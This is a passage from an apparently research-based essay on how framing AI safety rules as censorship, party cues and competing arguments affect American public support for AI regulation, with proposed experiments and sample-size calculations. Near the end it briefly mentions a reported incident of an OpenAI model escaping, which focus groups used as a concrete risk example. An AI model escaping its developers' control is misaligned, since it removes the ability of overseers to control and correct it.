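The groups also tested a script against regulation, which promised gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants found many of its claims unconvincing, but the script did not use the censorship frame, so this is weak evidence that the frame would fail. Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. An opponent who calls a bill censorship may gain most by keeping voters focused on the government rather than on what the bill requires.

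In the experiments with political statements and news articles, warnings about AI raised support for regulation by more than praise for AI lowered it. This doesn't necessarily favour supporters of AI rules, because the censorship frame is also a warning, about the government, and could benefit from the same tendency to respond more strongly to threats than to promises.

### The missing experiment

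A direct test would need at least eight groups to combine four descriptions with two rules. Each participant would read a plain summary of one rule, then one added passage or none. The disclosure rule could follow AB 2013 and require companies to publish a summary of their training data. The output rule could ban AI systems from producing realistic fake videos of political candidates before an election. Similar proposals start with broad support. In the 2025 Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation found that 74% favoured disclosing training information to the government and 80% favoured banning deepfakes in campaign ads.

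| Description | Disclosure rule | Output rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Summary of the rule only | Summary of the rule only |
| Censorship frame | The government would force companies to speak | The government would decide what people may create with AI |
| Fraud frame | Buyers could see whether companies mislead them about their products | Voters would not be tricked by fake videos |
| Safety frame | Outside experts could spot dangerous material in the data | Fake videos could not provoke violence before an election |

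The passages should be equally long and should not name a speaker, since a politician's name could itself affect responses. The control group should read an unrelated passage of the same length so that researchers can apply the same attention checks to everyone. This would avoid the problem in the mock-article experiment, where only readers of the articles could fail the 30-second test.

Researchers would have to decide whether to use the same censorship passage for both rules. The table words the passage differently for each rule, which tests the strongest fair version of the charge. Researchers could instead use a single claim for both, such as that officials would control what AI may say. That claim is roughly true of the output rule but false of the disclosure rule, so this design would test whether voters notice when the charge doesn't fit. It is also closer to actual politics, where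 speakers call both kinds of rule censorship. A researcher who wanted the most alarming version could borrow from FIRE (2026), whose poll found that people worried most about laws that officials could use against their critics.

Researchers should first ask participants whether they support the rule, then whether they think it lets officials decide what AI may say, and how much free speech matters to them in this case. If the frame changes what participants think officials can do, it probably gave them a new belief about the rule. If it changes only how much free speech matters to them, it probably made them give free speech more weight. Researchers could also let participants send a real message to a state legislator, since the petition experiment showed how few people act on the opinions they report.

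If the censorship frame lowered support for the output rule much more than for the disclosure rule, voters would appear to be responding to how well the charge fits each rule. If it lowered support for both by the same amount, the word itself would seem to cause most of the drop. Unchanged support for the disclosure rule would be encouraging for its supporters, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a modest drop.

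### How many people it would take

Suppose 70% of the control group supports a rule and researchers want to detect a shift of three percentage points. That is close to the 2.6-point effect of the optimistic political statement. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, using a two-sided test, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. The 80% is called the power of the experiment. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

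n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share who support the rule and d is the shift in that share. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.03, the formula gives about 3,660 people per group. It assumes that answers vary about equally in both groups. A more exact calculation gives about 3,760 if the frame lowers support to 67%, and about 3,550 if it raises support to 73%.

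The number of people needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so small effects require very large samples. If 40% of the effect remained at a later follow-up, the shift would fall from 3 points to 1.2. Detecting a shift 2.5 times smaller would take 6.25 times as many people, or about 22,900 per group.

Suppose the censorship frame lowers support for the output rule by six points and for the disclosure rule by three. To detect the three-point difference between these effects, researchers would need about twice as many people in each group as they would to detect a three-point effect on one rule, because the comparison involves four uncertain percentages instead of two.

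| What the researchers want to detect | People per group | Total for eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-point effect of one frame on one rule | 3,660 | 29,300 |
| A 3-point difference between a frame's effects on the two rules | 7,320 | 58,600 |
| 40% of a 3-point effect at follow-up | 22,900 | 183,200 |

The follow-up figures count only people who return, so researchers would have to recruit more at the start. They could save money by following up only the control and censorship groups for one rule, which would require about 45,800 people to return. If a quarter of participants dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 61,100.

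Researchers could use even fewer participants by asking them about the rule both before and after they read the frame. Much of the variation in answers comes from differences that already existed between people, and the first answer lets researchers subtract some of it. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the required sample would fall by about half, to roughly 1,870 per group for the basic test. But people who have just stated an opinion may want to stick to it, which could make the frame's effect look smaller than it is.

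The full design also has six comparisons with a control group, one for each combination of frame and rule. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four. Researchers could name one main comparison in advance or apply a stricter test to all six. The stricter test would raise the basic requirement to about 5,650 participants per group.

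Most existing experiments are small by these standards. With 500 people per group, about the size of the groups that read about campaign deception, an experiment can reliably detect a shift from 70% support only if it is about eight points or more.

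## Who makes the claim and whether partisans follow

Republican staff on a House committee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, xAI and FIRE have all described AI rules as censorship or something close to it. A voter may trust one of these sources and distrust another.

The effect of the censorship charge can depend on who makes it. People may believe an argument more readily when it comes from someone they trust. A politician also signals where a party stands, and supporters may follow without considering the argument. Listeners who dislike the speaker may move the other way. If Donald Trump calls a state law censorship and Republicans turn against it, he may have convinced them that the law threatens free speech, or they may simply have sided with him. Supporters of the law could answer an argument about speech by explaining what the law requires, but they would probably need a prominent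 Republican on their side to counter a party signal.

### Credible and discredited sources

Druckman, in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, used two laboratory experiments to test whether a frame's effect depends on its source. In one, participants read frames about government help for the poor, attributed either to Colin Powell, the former general, or to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. The other again used the Ku Klux Klan rally, with a free-speech or public-safety story attributed to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames changed opinions when they were attributed to Powell or the *Times*, but had no clear effect when they were attributed to Springer or the *Enquirer*.

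Druckman concluded that politicians and journalists can't move opinion just by choosing a clever description. An online experiment during Germany's 2013 election campaign, reported in *Investigating the Limits of Framing Effects*, also found that a more credible media source strengthened a framing effect.

Few people who call AI rules censorship are as easy to dismiss as a tabloid. xAI has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding disclosure, which may make some voters doubt its account of California's training-data law. FIRE has less to gain financially and has a record of defending unpopular speakers. Druckman's experiments and the German one compared reputable sources with disreputable ones, so they can't show how much a stake in the outcome would reduce a speaker's influence. Credibility also depends on the listener, and a conservative today may trust the *Times* less than Druckman's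 participants did.

### Party signals and policy content

The best-known evidence that partisans follow their party whatever it proposes comes from Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), a set of four experiments. For the first, Cohen selected 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who identified strongly with a party and felt strongly about welfare. Each read a fake newspaper report about a state welfare plan, supposedly as part of a memory test.

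Half the students read about a plan more generous than any real program in the country. It paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other half read about a plan harsher than any real program, which paid $250 a month, offered partial insurance and cut families off after 18 months. Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. In one version of the report, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and in the other the percentages were reversed.

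| Students | Average support if their party backed the plan (1 to 7) | Average support if their party opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Liberals supported the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the lavish one if Republicans did. The plan's generosity had no detectable effect of its own on either group. Yet the students said the plan's details and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinions most, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican least.

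After Cohen discarded seven students' answers, about nine students remained in each of the eight combinations of ideology, plan and party support. Groups that small can reveal a gap of two or three points on a seven-point scale, but they could easily miss a modest effect of the plan's content. The report students read also gave both parties' positions and quoted a politician from each. A liberal who opposed the plan may have been following Democrats, rejecting Republicans or responding to the quoted arguments.

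Cohen argues that a party's position changes what people think a policy is. In his fourth experiment, party support altered the facts participants assumed about a policy and the moral values they connected with it. He expected this mainly when a policy is ambiguous, and less on familiar questions such as abortion. AI rules are unfamiliar to most voters, so a Republican who hears only that the party opposes a disclosure rule might assume that the rule lets officials control chatbots, even if nobody has used the word "censorship".

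Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used positions Trump had really taken. He had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy, so they could attach his name to either kind and see whether people followed. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives. The last group is the most surprising, because people with firm conservative principles should resist a liberal policy whoever endorses it. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideology does. But they studied only one unusually dominant leader, and people may not follow a Commerce secretary or a committee chairman as readily.

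Partisans may still respond to arguments. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden, and asked each for an opinion on five of 24 issues. On each issue, people saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Republicans read that a Senate report had found waterboarding a poor way to get reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported the practice.

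This design can show whether a leader's position stops people from listening. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, 60% of a party's voters support an AI rule, hearing of their leader's opposition lowers support by six points, and a safety argument raises it by four.

| What people see | Support if they still weigh the argument | Support if loyalty blocks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
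| Leader's opposition | 54% | 54% |
| Safety argument | 64% | 64% |
| Both | 58% | 54% |

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed?*, Rand and Tappin report that people moved toward their leader's position but responded to the opposing argument about as much when they knew that position as when they did not. Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up under several further checks.

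The researchers acknowledge that they presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media normally supply. A Republican who hears Trump oppose an AI rule will often hear his reasons too, and perhaps an attack on the rule's supporters. Still, the study used a far larger sample than Cohen's first experiment and covered many issues, so it is much stronger evidence about whether persuasion can cross party lines. It suggests that a good safety argument would still gain some Republican support for a rule that Trump opposes, although his opposition could reduce support by more than the argument adds.

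Information about the rule may also weaken the effect of party signals. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises two large experiments in which clear information about a policy reduced the influence of party positions, whereas urging people to think harder did not. Supporters of a disclosure rule might therefore benefit from publishing its text. But in another national survey experiment, people who received much more information about a policy were still almost as likely to follow their leader.

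Party signals may also influence people less in ordinary life than in surveys. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 article by Rasmus Skytte, reports that party positions in real news coverage barely changed most people's views of policy. Real stories include other details, and readers may already know where the parties stand.

### When the speaker puts people off

The clearest evidence that a speaker can drive people away comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* tested messages about vaccination and other precautions in collaboration with health authorities. Endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised those intentions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and seldom divided people by party.

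If AI rules work the same way, a prominent Republican who calls a state law censorship could reduce Republican support for it and increase Democratic support. These shifts could cancel out in a poll's average, but in a legislature where one party holds most of the seats, the shift within that party could matter more.

Many experiments compare a speaker from the participant's own party only with a speaker from the other party, so they can't separate attraction to the first from rejection of the second. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* has this limitation, but it is a useful comparison for AI because it concerns another unfamiliar technology, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Republicans supported the technology 0.37 points more on a scale from 0 to 10 when the information came from a Republican rather than a Democrat, and Democrats supported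 it 0.41 points more when it came from a Democrat. Sharing the speaker's party raised trust in the speaker about three times as much as it raised support.

A speaker can also gain influence by taking an unexpected side. In Cohen's first experiment, students rated the harsh welfare plan somewhat higher when Democrats supported it, and the generous one higher when Republicans did, regardless of the students' own ideology. Cohen had not predicted this, and the result for Democrats was marginal. If the pattern holds, the Knight Institute's support for California's training-data law may be especially influential, since people expect a free-speech group to oppose government demands on speakers. A Democratic legislator who called an AI bill censorship might likewise be more persuasive than a Republican who did.

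### Senate leaders and limits on speech

The experiment closest to a politician's claim about censorship is Joshua Berry's master's thesis at Oxford, *Valuing Free Speech*, which tested whether party leaders could change Americans' views on limits to online and public speech. In 2024 Berry recruited 3,181 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of six groups that each read a single post. The posts came from the Senate leadership of one party and did not name a senator.

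| Position in the post | Democratic version | Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| For limits on online speech | Yes | Yes |
| Against limits on online speech | Yes | Yes |
| For limits on public speech offline | Yes | Yes |
| Against limits on public speech offline | No | No |

Berry modelled the posts on real statements made after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, when leaders of both parties called for unity and calmer language. He told participants the posts were hypothetical and asked them to imagine they were real. Before and after seeing the post, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far companies should moderate online content and how far the government should restrict hate speech in public.

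The posts had no consistent effect on either rating, overall or within each party, even when Berry controlled for age, education and ideology. People who identified more strongly with a party did not follow its leaders more. Berry had expected them to, and the result doesn't fit Barber and Pope's finding about strong Republicans.

A few results on secondary questions did suggest an effect. Posts about speech limits generally lowered support for action by private companies, and Republicans became more opposed to moderation after seeing a Democratic post in favour of it. Strong Republicans also tended to react against speech limits whichever post they saw. Republicans seem to have been rejecting the other party's message or responding to a reminder of a value they already held. But Berry examined many outcomes and subgroups, so some differences would be statistically significant by chance.

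Of the 2,723 participants who read a post, 1,077 could say afterwards who had written it but not what it argued. Participants had the most trouble identifying the argument when it contradicted the party's usual position, as when Democratic leaders opposed moderation. They may have noticed the party and filled in the argument they expected. If voters do the same with AI, some might hear a Republican defend a safety rule and think the speaker had attacked it.

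The 1,159 participants who remembered both speaker and message showed more signs of partisan effects. Berry rightly treats this as suggestive. Participants were randomly assigned a post, but which post they saw could affect whether they remembered it, so people who passed the memory check in one group may differ from those who passed in another. For example, someone who forgot an unwelcome message would drop out of the comparison.

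The thesis is weak evidence that politicians can't change opinions about speech. Each participant saw one post once and knew it was invented. The sample was 119 people short of the 3,300 Berry had planned, and he says readers should treat the findings like those of a pilot study.

With about 450 people in each of seven groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between one post and the control group, close to what researchers usually call a small effect. If a third of each group were Republicans, the smallest reliably detectable effect among them would be about 0.32 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a shift among Republicans of about 0.25 standard deviations, which is how much support for an AI moratorium shifted after people read about deceptive campaigns. Berry's questions before the post would lower both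 detection thresholds somewhat, but they might anchor people to their first answers.

Berry suspects that Americans are so committed to free speech that a passing remark can't change their views, but he acknowledges that his design can't distinguish this explanation from a weak message. Hearing trusted politicians repeat the accusation for years might have an effect that one fictional post did not, and may already have shaped the control group's answers.

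### Republicans and Democrats since 2024

The parties' views of AI have moved apart since Trump won the 2024 election. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has surveyed 11 new people every day since April 2024 at his own expense. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 Americans had rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to 3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Most of the decline came after a peak around April 2025.

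Republican support has exceeded Democratic support in Jones's monthly averages since December 2024, the month after the election. The timing of the crossover is approximate because each month's sample has only about 330 people, and each party makes up only part of it. The difference between the parties' trends over the whole period is much clearer.

Attitudes toward AI companies changed in a similar way. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to the annual company reputation ranking that Axios publishes with the Harris Poll. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, while 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

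Public concern about AI had been growing before this split. The Pew Research Center found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Support for AI development has fallen overall since the election, with partisans' views changing at different rates, so the shift can't be explained simply by Republicans becoming enthusiastic.

Elite cues are a plausible explanation. Trump embraced the AI industry from the first full day of his second term, when he hosted OpenAI's Sam Altman at the White House, and Republicans became relatively friendlier to AI as he did. Anthropic is a partial exception, but its case may support the same explanation. In 2026 it angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation differs by only one point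 between the parties, so it didn't gain the Republican advantage that OpenAI did. But many respondents may never have heard of the dispute, and Axios also found that companies with narrow partisan gaps generally have better reputations.

Other explanations fit the same trends. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party controls the federal government, even without following any particular statement. In earlier Pew polls, Democrats' support for government action to restrict false information similarly fell after Trump returned to office. Axios points to age, because young voters lean Democratic and worry about losing entry-level jobs. Republican support would also rise without anyone changing their mind about AI if technology enthusiasts became Republicans after 2024.

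A panel survey that interviewed the same people before and after Trump took office could rule out changes in party membership. To isolate the effect of his statements, researchers would still need to show them to some people and not to others.

Views of AI also differ from views of AI rules. Republicans could approve of OpenAI and still want the government to test its models. In recent polls, most Republicans favour more regulation, though by smaller margins than Democrats. The gap between the parties disappeared in the 2025 Maryland survey, where people read about a specific testing requirement and the case for and against it. This fits the experiments in which information weakened party signals, though the Maryland survey also differed from the other polls in wording and date.

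### Republican divisions over preemption

Prominent Republicans resisted preemption, a federal block on state AI rules, even though Trump has repeatedly backed it. This is harder to explain with the elite-cue account, because his support should have won over the party if Republicans simply followed him.

Texas Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate in the summer of 2025 after other Republicans withdrew their support. When the administration tried again late that year by suggesting that preemption be attached to a defence bill, governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah objected publicly, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who helped ban the use of AI to make sexually explicit content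 featuring children, said that preemption would obliterate important work by the states.

DeSantis also used the language of freedom against the industry. He compared the attempt to block state AI laws to mask mandates during the pandemic, casting the federal government as imposing its will, and warned that "your freedom can also be undermined by these massive companies". Those who call AI safety rules censorship appeal to conservatives' fear of government power over speech, while DeSantis appealed to fear of a few companies' power over society. A Republican who shares both worries could accept the argument against "woke" regulators and still want Florida to write its own AI law.

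Elite cues can still influence voters when a party's politicians disagree. Republican voters heard Trump support preemption and their governor, DeSantis, oppose it, and they could have taken either position as a signal from the party. The national experiment in which extra information made little difference also tested this kind of split. Republicans followed their leader about as closely when other figures in their party disagreed. Democrats followed theirs less closely when that happened, but still to a considerable degree. On that evidence, Trump's backing should still have won preemption some Republican support in a poll, despite DeSantis's opposition.

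The views of party activists are poor evidence about voters. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs a group that campaigns for AI guardrails, told reporters that Trump's base opposed preemption and that a "small cabal of tech bros" was pressuring Trump. He may be right, but he has a reason to describe the base as agreeing with him.

General polls are a weak test too, because pollsters ask whether the government does too little to regulate AI without telling people that Trump wants to block state laws. A Republican who answers "too little" may know nothing about preemption, may prefer a single federal rule, or may disagree with the president. Only the last would be evidence of resistance to a party signal.

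A survey could separate these possibilities by describing preemption in the same words to four random groups of Republicans. The first would be told nothing about who supports or opposes it, the second that Trump supports it, the third that several Republican governors oppose it, and the fourth both. If about half of the first group favoured preemption, detecting a five-point effect of Trump's support would take around 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 in all. Adding the claim that state AI rules censor speech, with and without Trump's name, would show whether his supporters respond to the argument or to him, but would require eight groups and twice as many Republicans.

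## What happens when opposing frames meet

A voter who hears a politician call an AI bill censorship may also hear its sponsor call it protection from fraud or danger. Most framing experiments use a one-sided design, in which each participant sees only one frame and the researchers compare the groups, as in the first Klan rally experiment by Nelson and colleagues.

An experiment that shows each person only one frame overstates how much either side can achieve when voters hear both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people support a disclosure rule after reading a plain summary, 62% after the censorship frame and 76% after the fraud frame. The experiment would report a 14-point gap between the two frames. If 69% of voters who hear both support the rule, the two campaigns together have lowered support by one point.

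One-sided results are still useful, because some people follow only news outlets that carry one side of a dispute. But a bill that reaches a vote usually has defenders, so its opponents can't assume that voters will hear only their side.

### Hearing both sides

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault described the prevailing view as being that frames can leave citizens "readily blown from one side of an issue to the very opposite". They argued that researchers had reached this view by removing the competition that politics normally involves. In their own experiments, on spending for the poor and on a rally by an extremist group, some participants heard one frame, some heard the other, and some heard both.

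Hearing only one frame moved some people away from the position that fit their values, but people who heard both frames tended to return to it. For example, someone who cares more about public order than free expression might favor allowing a rally after hearing only the free speech argument, but oppose it after also hearing the public order argument.

Opposing frames can have an effect even when average support stays the same. Suppose half of voters care most about limiting government and half about preventing harm, and that 60% of the first group and 80% of the second support an AI rule before the debate. If both frames remind people of what they care about, support might move to 50% and 90%. The average would still be 70%, but the gap between the groups would grow from 20 to 40 points.

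People must also know which of their values applies. This is easier when they are judging a rally than an AI rule. Many Americans distrust both the government that would enforce the rule and the companies that would have to obey it, so hearing "censorship" from one side and "fraud" from the other may not help them decide whether to support the rule.

### Strong and weak frames

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames more fully in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which reports two experiments with adults and college students. One was about a proposal to manage urban growth, and the other was about an extremist group that wanted to hold a rally.

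Before the main experiments, they asked other people to rate how effective various arguments were, and classed the frames as strong or weak by those ratings. They used these four frames on urban growth.

| Position | Strong frame | Weak frame |
|---|---|---|
| For managing growth | It would preserve open space | It would build closer communities |
| Against managing growth | It would have economic costs, such as dearer housing | Voters lack the competence to decide the question |

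In the main experiments, participants read no frame, a single frame, the same frame more than once, or a mixture of opposing frames. In some mixtures, one side's frame appeared more often than the other's.

Strong frames moved opinion when they appeared alone, and weak ones did little. When people read two strong opposing frames, the effects roughly cancelled out, and opinion stayed close to that of people who had read neither. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one. Adding the weak frame sometimes seems to have pushed people further in that direction than the strong frame did alone, perhaps because the poor argument made the good one look better. A frame's strength mattered much more than how often it was repeated.

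A supporter who answers "censorship" with a vague phrase about responsible innovation could therefore do worse than one who says nothing. Opponents face a similar risk. If voters find it far-fetched to call a summary of training data "censorship," the charge could help the bill, provided its supporters have a strong argument of their own. Both points are inferences from an experiment about city planning. Chong and Druckman's finding on repetition also comes from a short exposure, so it can't show what years of hearing the same accusation would do.

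Saying that strong frames win is partly circular, since a strong frame is by definition one that people find persuasive. The separate ratings reduce the problem because they let the researchers predict the winner in advance, but they don't explain why a frame is strong. Chong and Druckman warn in *Framing Theory* (2007) that strong frames aren't necessarily better arguments and can rest on exaggeration or outright lies.

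Nobody appears to have pretested the censorship frame against the fraud frame for AI rules in this way. The closest substitute is the Maryland survey, where more people found the arguments for government testing convincing than the arguments against.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, also gives respondents both sides on some questions. The table shows four of the questions from its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains their wording and results.

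| Proposal | Opponents' argument in the question | Support | Oppose | Support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test advanced models before release | Too much government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, officials with too much control over which products reach the public | 65% | 19% | 66% |
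| Shared safety standards with other countries | Constraints on American AI, foreign influence over US companies | 55% | 26% | 49% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Costly disputes, leaks of proprietary information | 69% | 14% | 70% |

Of the four warnings, the one about officials controlling which products reach the public is closest to the censorship frame, and Republicans supported the proposal paired with it about as much as Democrats did (66% and 64%). Republican support was lowest for the proposal paired with the warning about foreign governments. AIPI showed every respondent both arguments, so the poll can't be used to measure how much any warning reduced support. None of the warnings mentioned speech, and a threat to what people may say or read might have alarmed more respondents than a threat to products.

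### Early and late replies

People rarely hear opposing frames at the same time. A committee chairman may call a bill censorship in March, and the sponsor may not answer until the floor debate in May.

Chong and Druckman studied such delays in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). Opposing messages that people received at the same time neutralised each other, as in the earlier work. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had processed the first message carefully held more stable opinions and gave more weight to that message.

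In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), the same researchers varied when and how often people saw a counter-frame. Its success depended on how strong people's opinions were by then. A reply has a better chance with someone who vaguely recalls hearing that a bill was bad than with someone who firmly opposes it as a threat to free speech. Most people probably have weak opinions about particular AI bills, which would favour whoever speaks last.

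That advantage may disappear when people choose what to read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012), Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper describe a health care experiment in which participants chose their own information over several weeks, as people do in ordinary life. They found that the first frame participants saw dominated and that participants rejected later ones. Letting people choose had about the same effect as repeating the early frame several times. Participants apparently sought out material that agreed with the first frame.

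These experiments suggest that supporters of an AI bill should describe it before their opponents do. Waiting until the final week to respond might work with voters who pay little attention, since the censorship charge would have faded and the reply would be fresh. But the people most likely to write to a legislator follow the issue and choose what they read about it. This is an inference, since none of the experiments concerned AI or measured letters to legislators.

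A reply can also appeal to the same value as the original frame. Both articles in the HomeFirst experiment appealed to free speech, and Nelson and colleagues found that which one people read affected their judgments about safety as well as their opinions of the rally. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read the article favouring the rally rated banning it only slightly better for safety than allowing it (3.09 to 2.94). The gap was wider among people who read the other article (3.40 to 2.67). An argument about free speech can therefore also make a danger look more serious.

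Nelson and colleagues describe this as a strategic choice. A speaker who would lose too much by conceding a popular value to the other side can argue that their own policy serves it better. However, each participant read only one of the two articles, so nobody read the argument that free speech protected the rally and then the reply to it. The experiment is good evidence that people can see the same value on either side of a dispute, but weaker evidence that claiming free speech will win back someone who has already accepted the censorship charge.

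### Three answers to the charge

Supporters of an AI safety requirement can answer the censorship charge by denying that the rule affects speech, adding explicit speech protections to it, or talking about the fraud or danger it is meant to prevent. No published experiment appears to have compared these answers for an AI rule, so any ranking of them is inference.

The weighing model helps show how they differ. The invented voter convinced by the censorship frame believes that officials will control what chatbots say. This voter scores the rule at +2 on safety and −4 on speech and weights the two equally, for an overall attitude of −1.0. The numbers below are also invented, and the safety score stays at +2 throughout.

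| What the voter hears next | Weight on safety | Weight on speech | Speech score | Overall attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −1.0 |
| A denial, which the voter believes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| A denial, which the voter rejects while thinking more about speech | 0.4 | 0.6 | −4 | −1.6 |
| A speech protection, which the voter mostly trusts | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| An account of the fraud or danger | 0.7 | 0.3 | −4 | +0.2 |
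| The account and the protection together | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1 | +1.1 |

On these assumptions, denying that the rule limits speech helps more than any other single reply if the voter believes the denial, but is worse than silence if the voter doesn't. Talking about the danger helps less, but it can persuade voters who still believe that the rule limits speech, because they can decide that the rule is worth having without admitting a mistake.

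Researchers could test these guesses by showing people the censorship frame and then randomly assigning them to read one of the three replies or no reply. With support near 70%, detecting a three-point difference between groups would take about 14,600 people across the four groups. A fifth group that read only a summary of the rule would show whether any reply fully restored support.

### Denying that the rule touches speech

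It is rarely accurate to say that AI safety rules don't regulate speech. A ban on certain images regulates expression, and even California's training-data law compels companies to speak. But supporters of that law can accurately say that it doesn't stop anyone from publishing or reading anything.

Facts may do little to limit a frame. In *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech*, the experiment on a foreign policy speech, the effect of elite descriptions depended little on what the speaker had said. The experiment did not test a rebuttal, so people may ignore a mismatch between the description and the speech until someone points it out.

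In Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), people saw a false negative claim about a political candidate and then a correction. Many accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. If the same happens with laws, a voter could agree that a bill does not censor anyone and still keep some of the suspicion that the accusation created. Other experiments are more encouraging because clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party signals, but they did not test whether such information can undo an accusation.

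Denying the accusation may also draw attention to it, because it is hard to say that a bill isn't censorship without using the word. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, gave its own side related advice in a dispute about public spending. On the page that carries its *MAHA Message Guidance*, the group says that "denying, dismissing, or minimizing fraud works against us". It found that Americans worried about both fraud and budget cuts, but far more about cuts when they had to choose. The parallel is loose, since the advice is partisan and concerns a different issue. Applied to AI, it would mean admitting that people have reason to worry about government control of speech, then arguing that another worry is greater.

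### Writing protections into the bill

Supporters can also change the bill. A clause could state that no official may use the law to require, alter or forbid lawful content, and that reports to an agency may not cover a model's opinions. People who doubt a sponsor's assurances could read the clause themselves, and reporters could quote it. The clause would also give Republicans who share the free-speech concern a reason to vote for the bill, though that is speculation.

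The evidence for this answer is indirect. The HomeFirst experiment suggests that opinion depends partly on which policy people think serves free expression, and a clause protecting speech could affect that judgment. Large majorities in polls want both AI rules and free speech, which also suggests that an answer offering both should appeal to many voters. But none of these studies showed one group a rule with a speech protection and another group the same rule without it.

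One drawback of the clause is that it confirms speech is at stake, which some voters may never have considered. It can also weaken a rule on AI outputs. For example, exempting satire from a ban on political deepfakes protects comedians, but it also lets people who make deceptive videos try claiming satire as a defence.

A critic like FIRE could fairly reply that a bill's general promise to respect the First Amendment adds nothing, because the Constitution already binds the state. If the bill bans "harmful" output, that promise could even contradict the ban. If it instead requires testing or reporting, supporters could answer by defining "incident" narrowly enough to exclude lawful opinions.

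### Naming the fraud or danger

The evidence is strongest for answering the censorship charge by naming the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Chong and Druckman found that a strong opposing frame could offset another strong frame, and experiments on AI found that stories of campaign deception and promises of safety both moved policy opinions. It is an inference that such messages would offset the censorship charge, because none of the AI experiments also presented that charge to participants.

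The type of harm a message describes may matter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They think warnings of extinction work less well because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the scenario. Some of the researchers work for organisations that run public campaigns, so they have practical experience but also an interest in how other campaigners write their messages. People who become more concerned may still not support a particular bill.

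Focus groups in the summer of 2026 complicate this advice. They suggest that people can take a catastrophic risk seriously if given a real example. Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The tests took place on July 28 and 29, and again on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

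Liberals found the July script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the case of the escaped OpenAI model, which it calls the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that participants then stopped treating future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and that several compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

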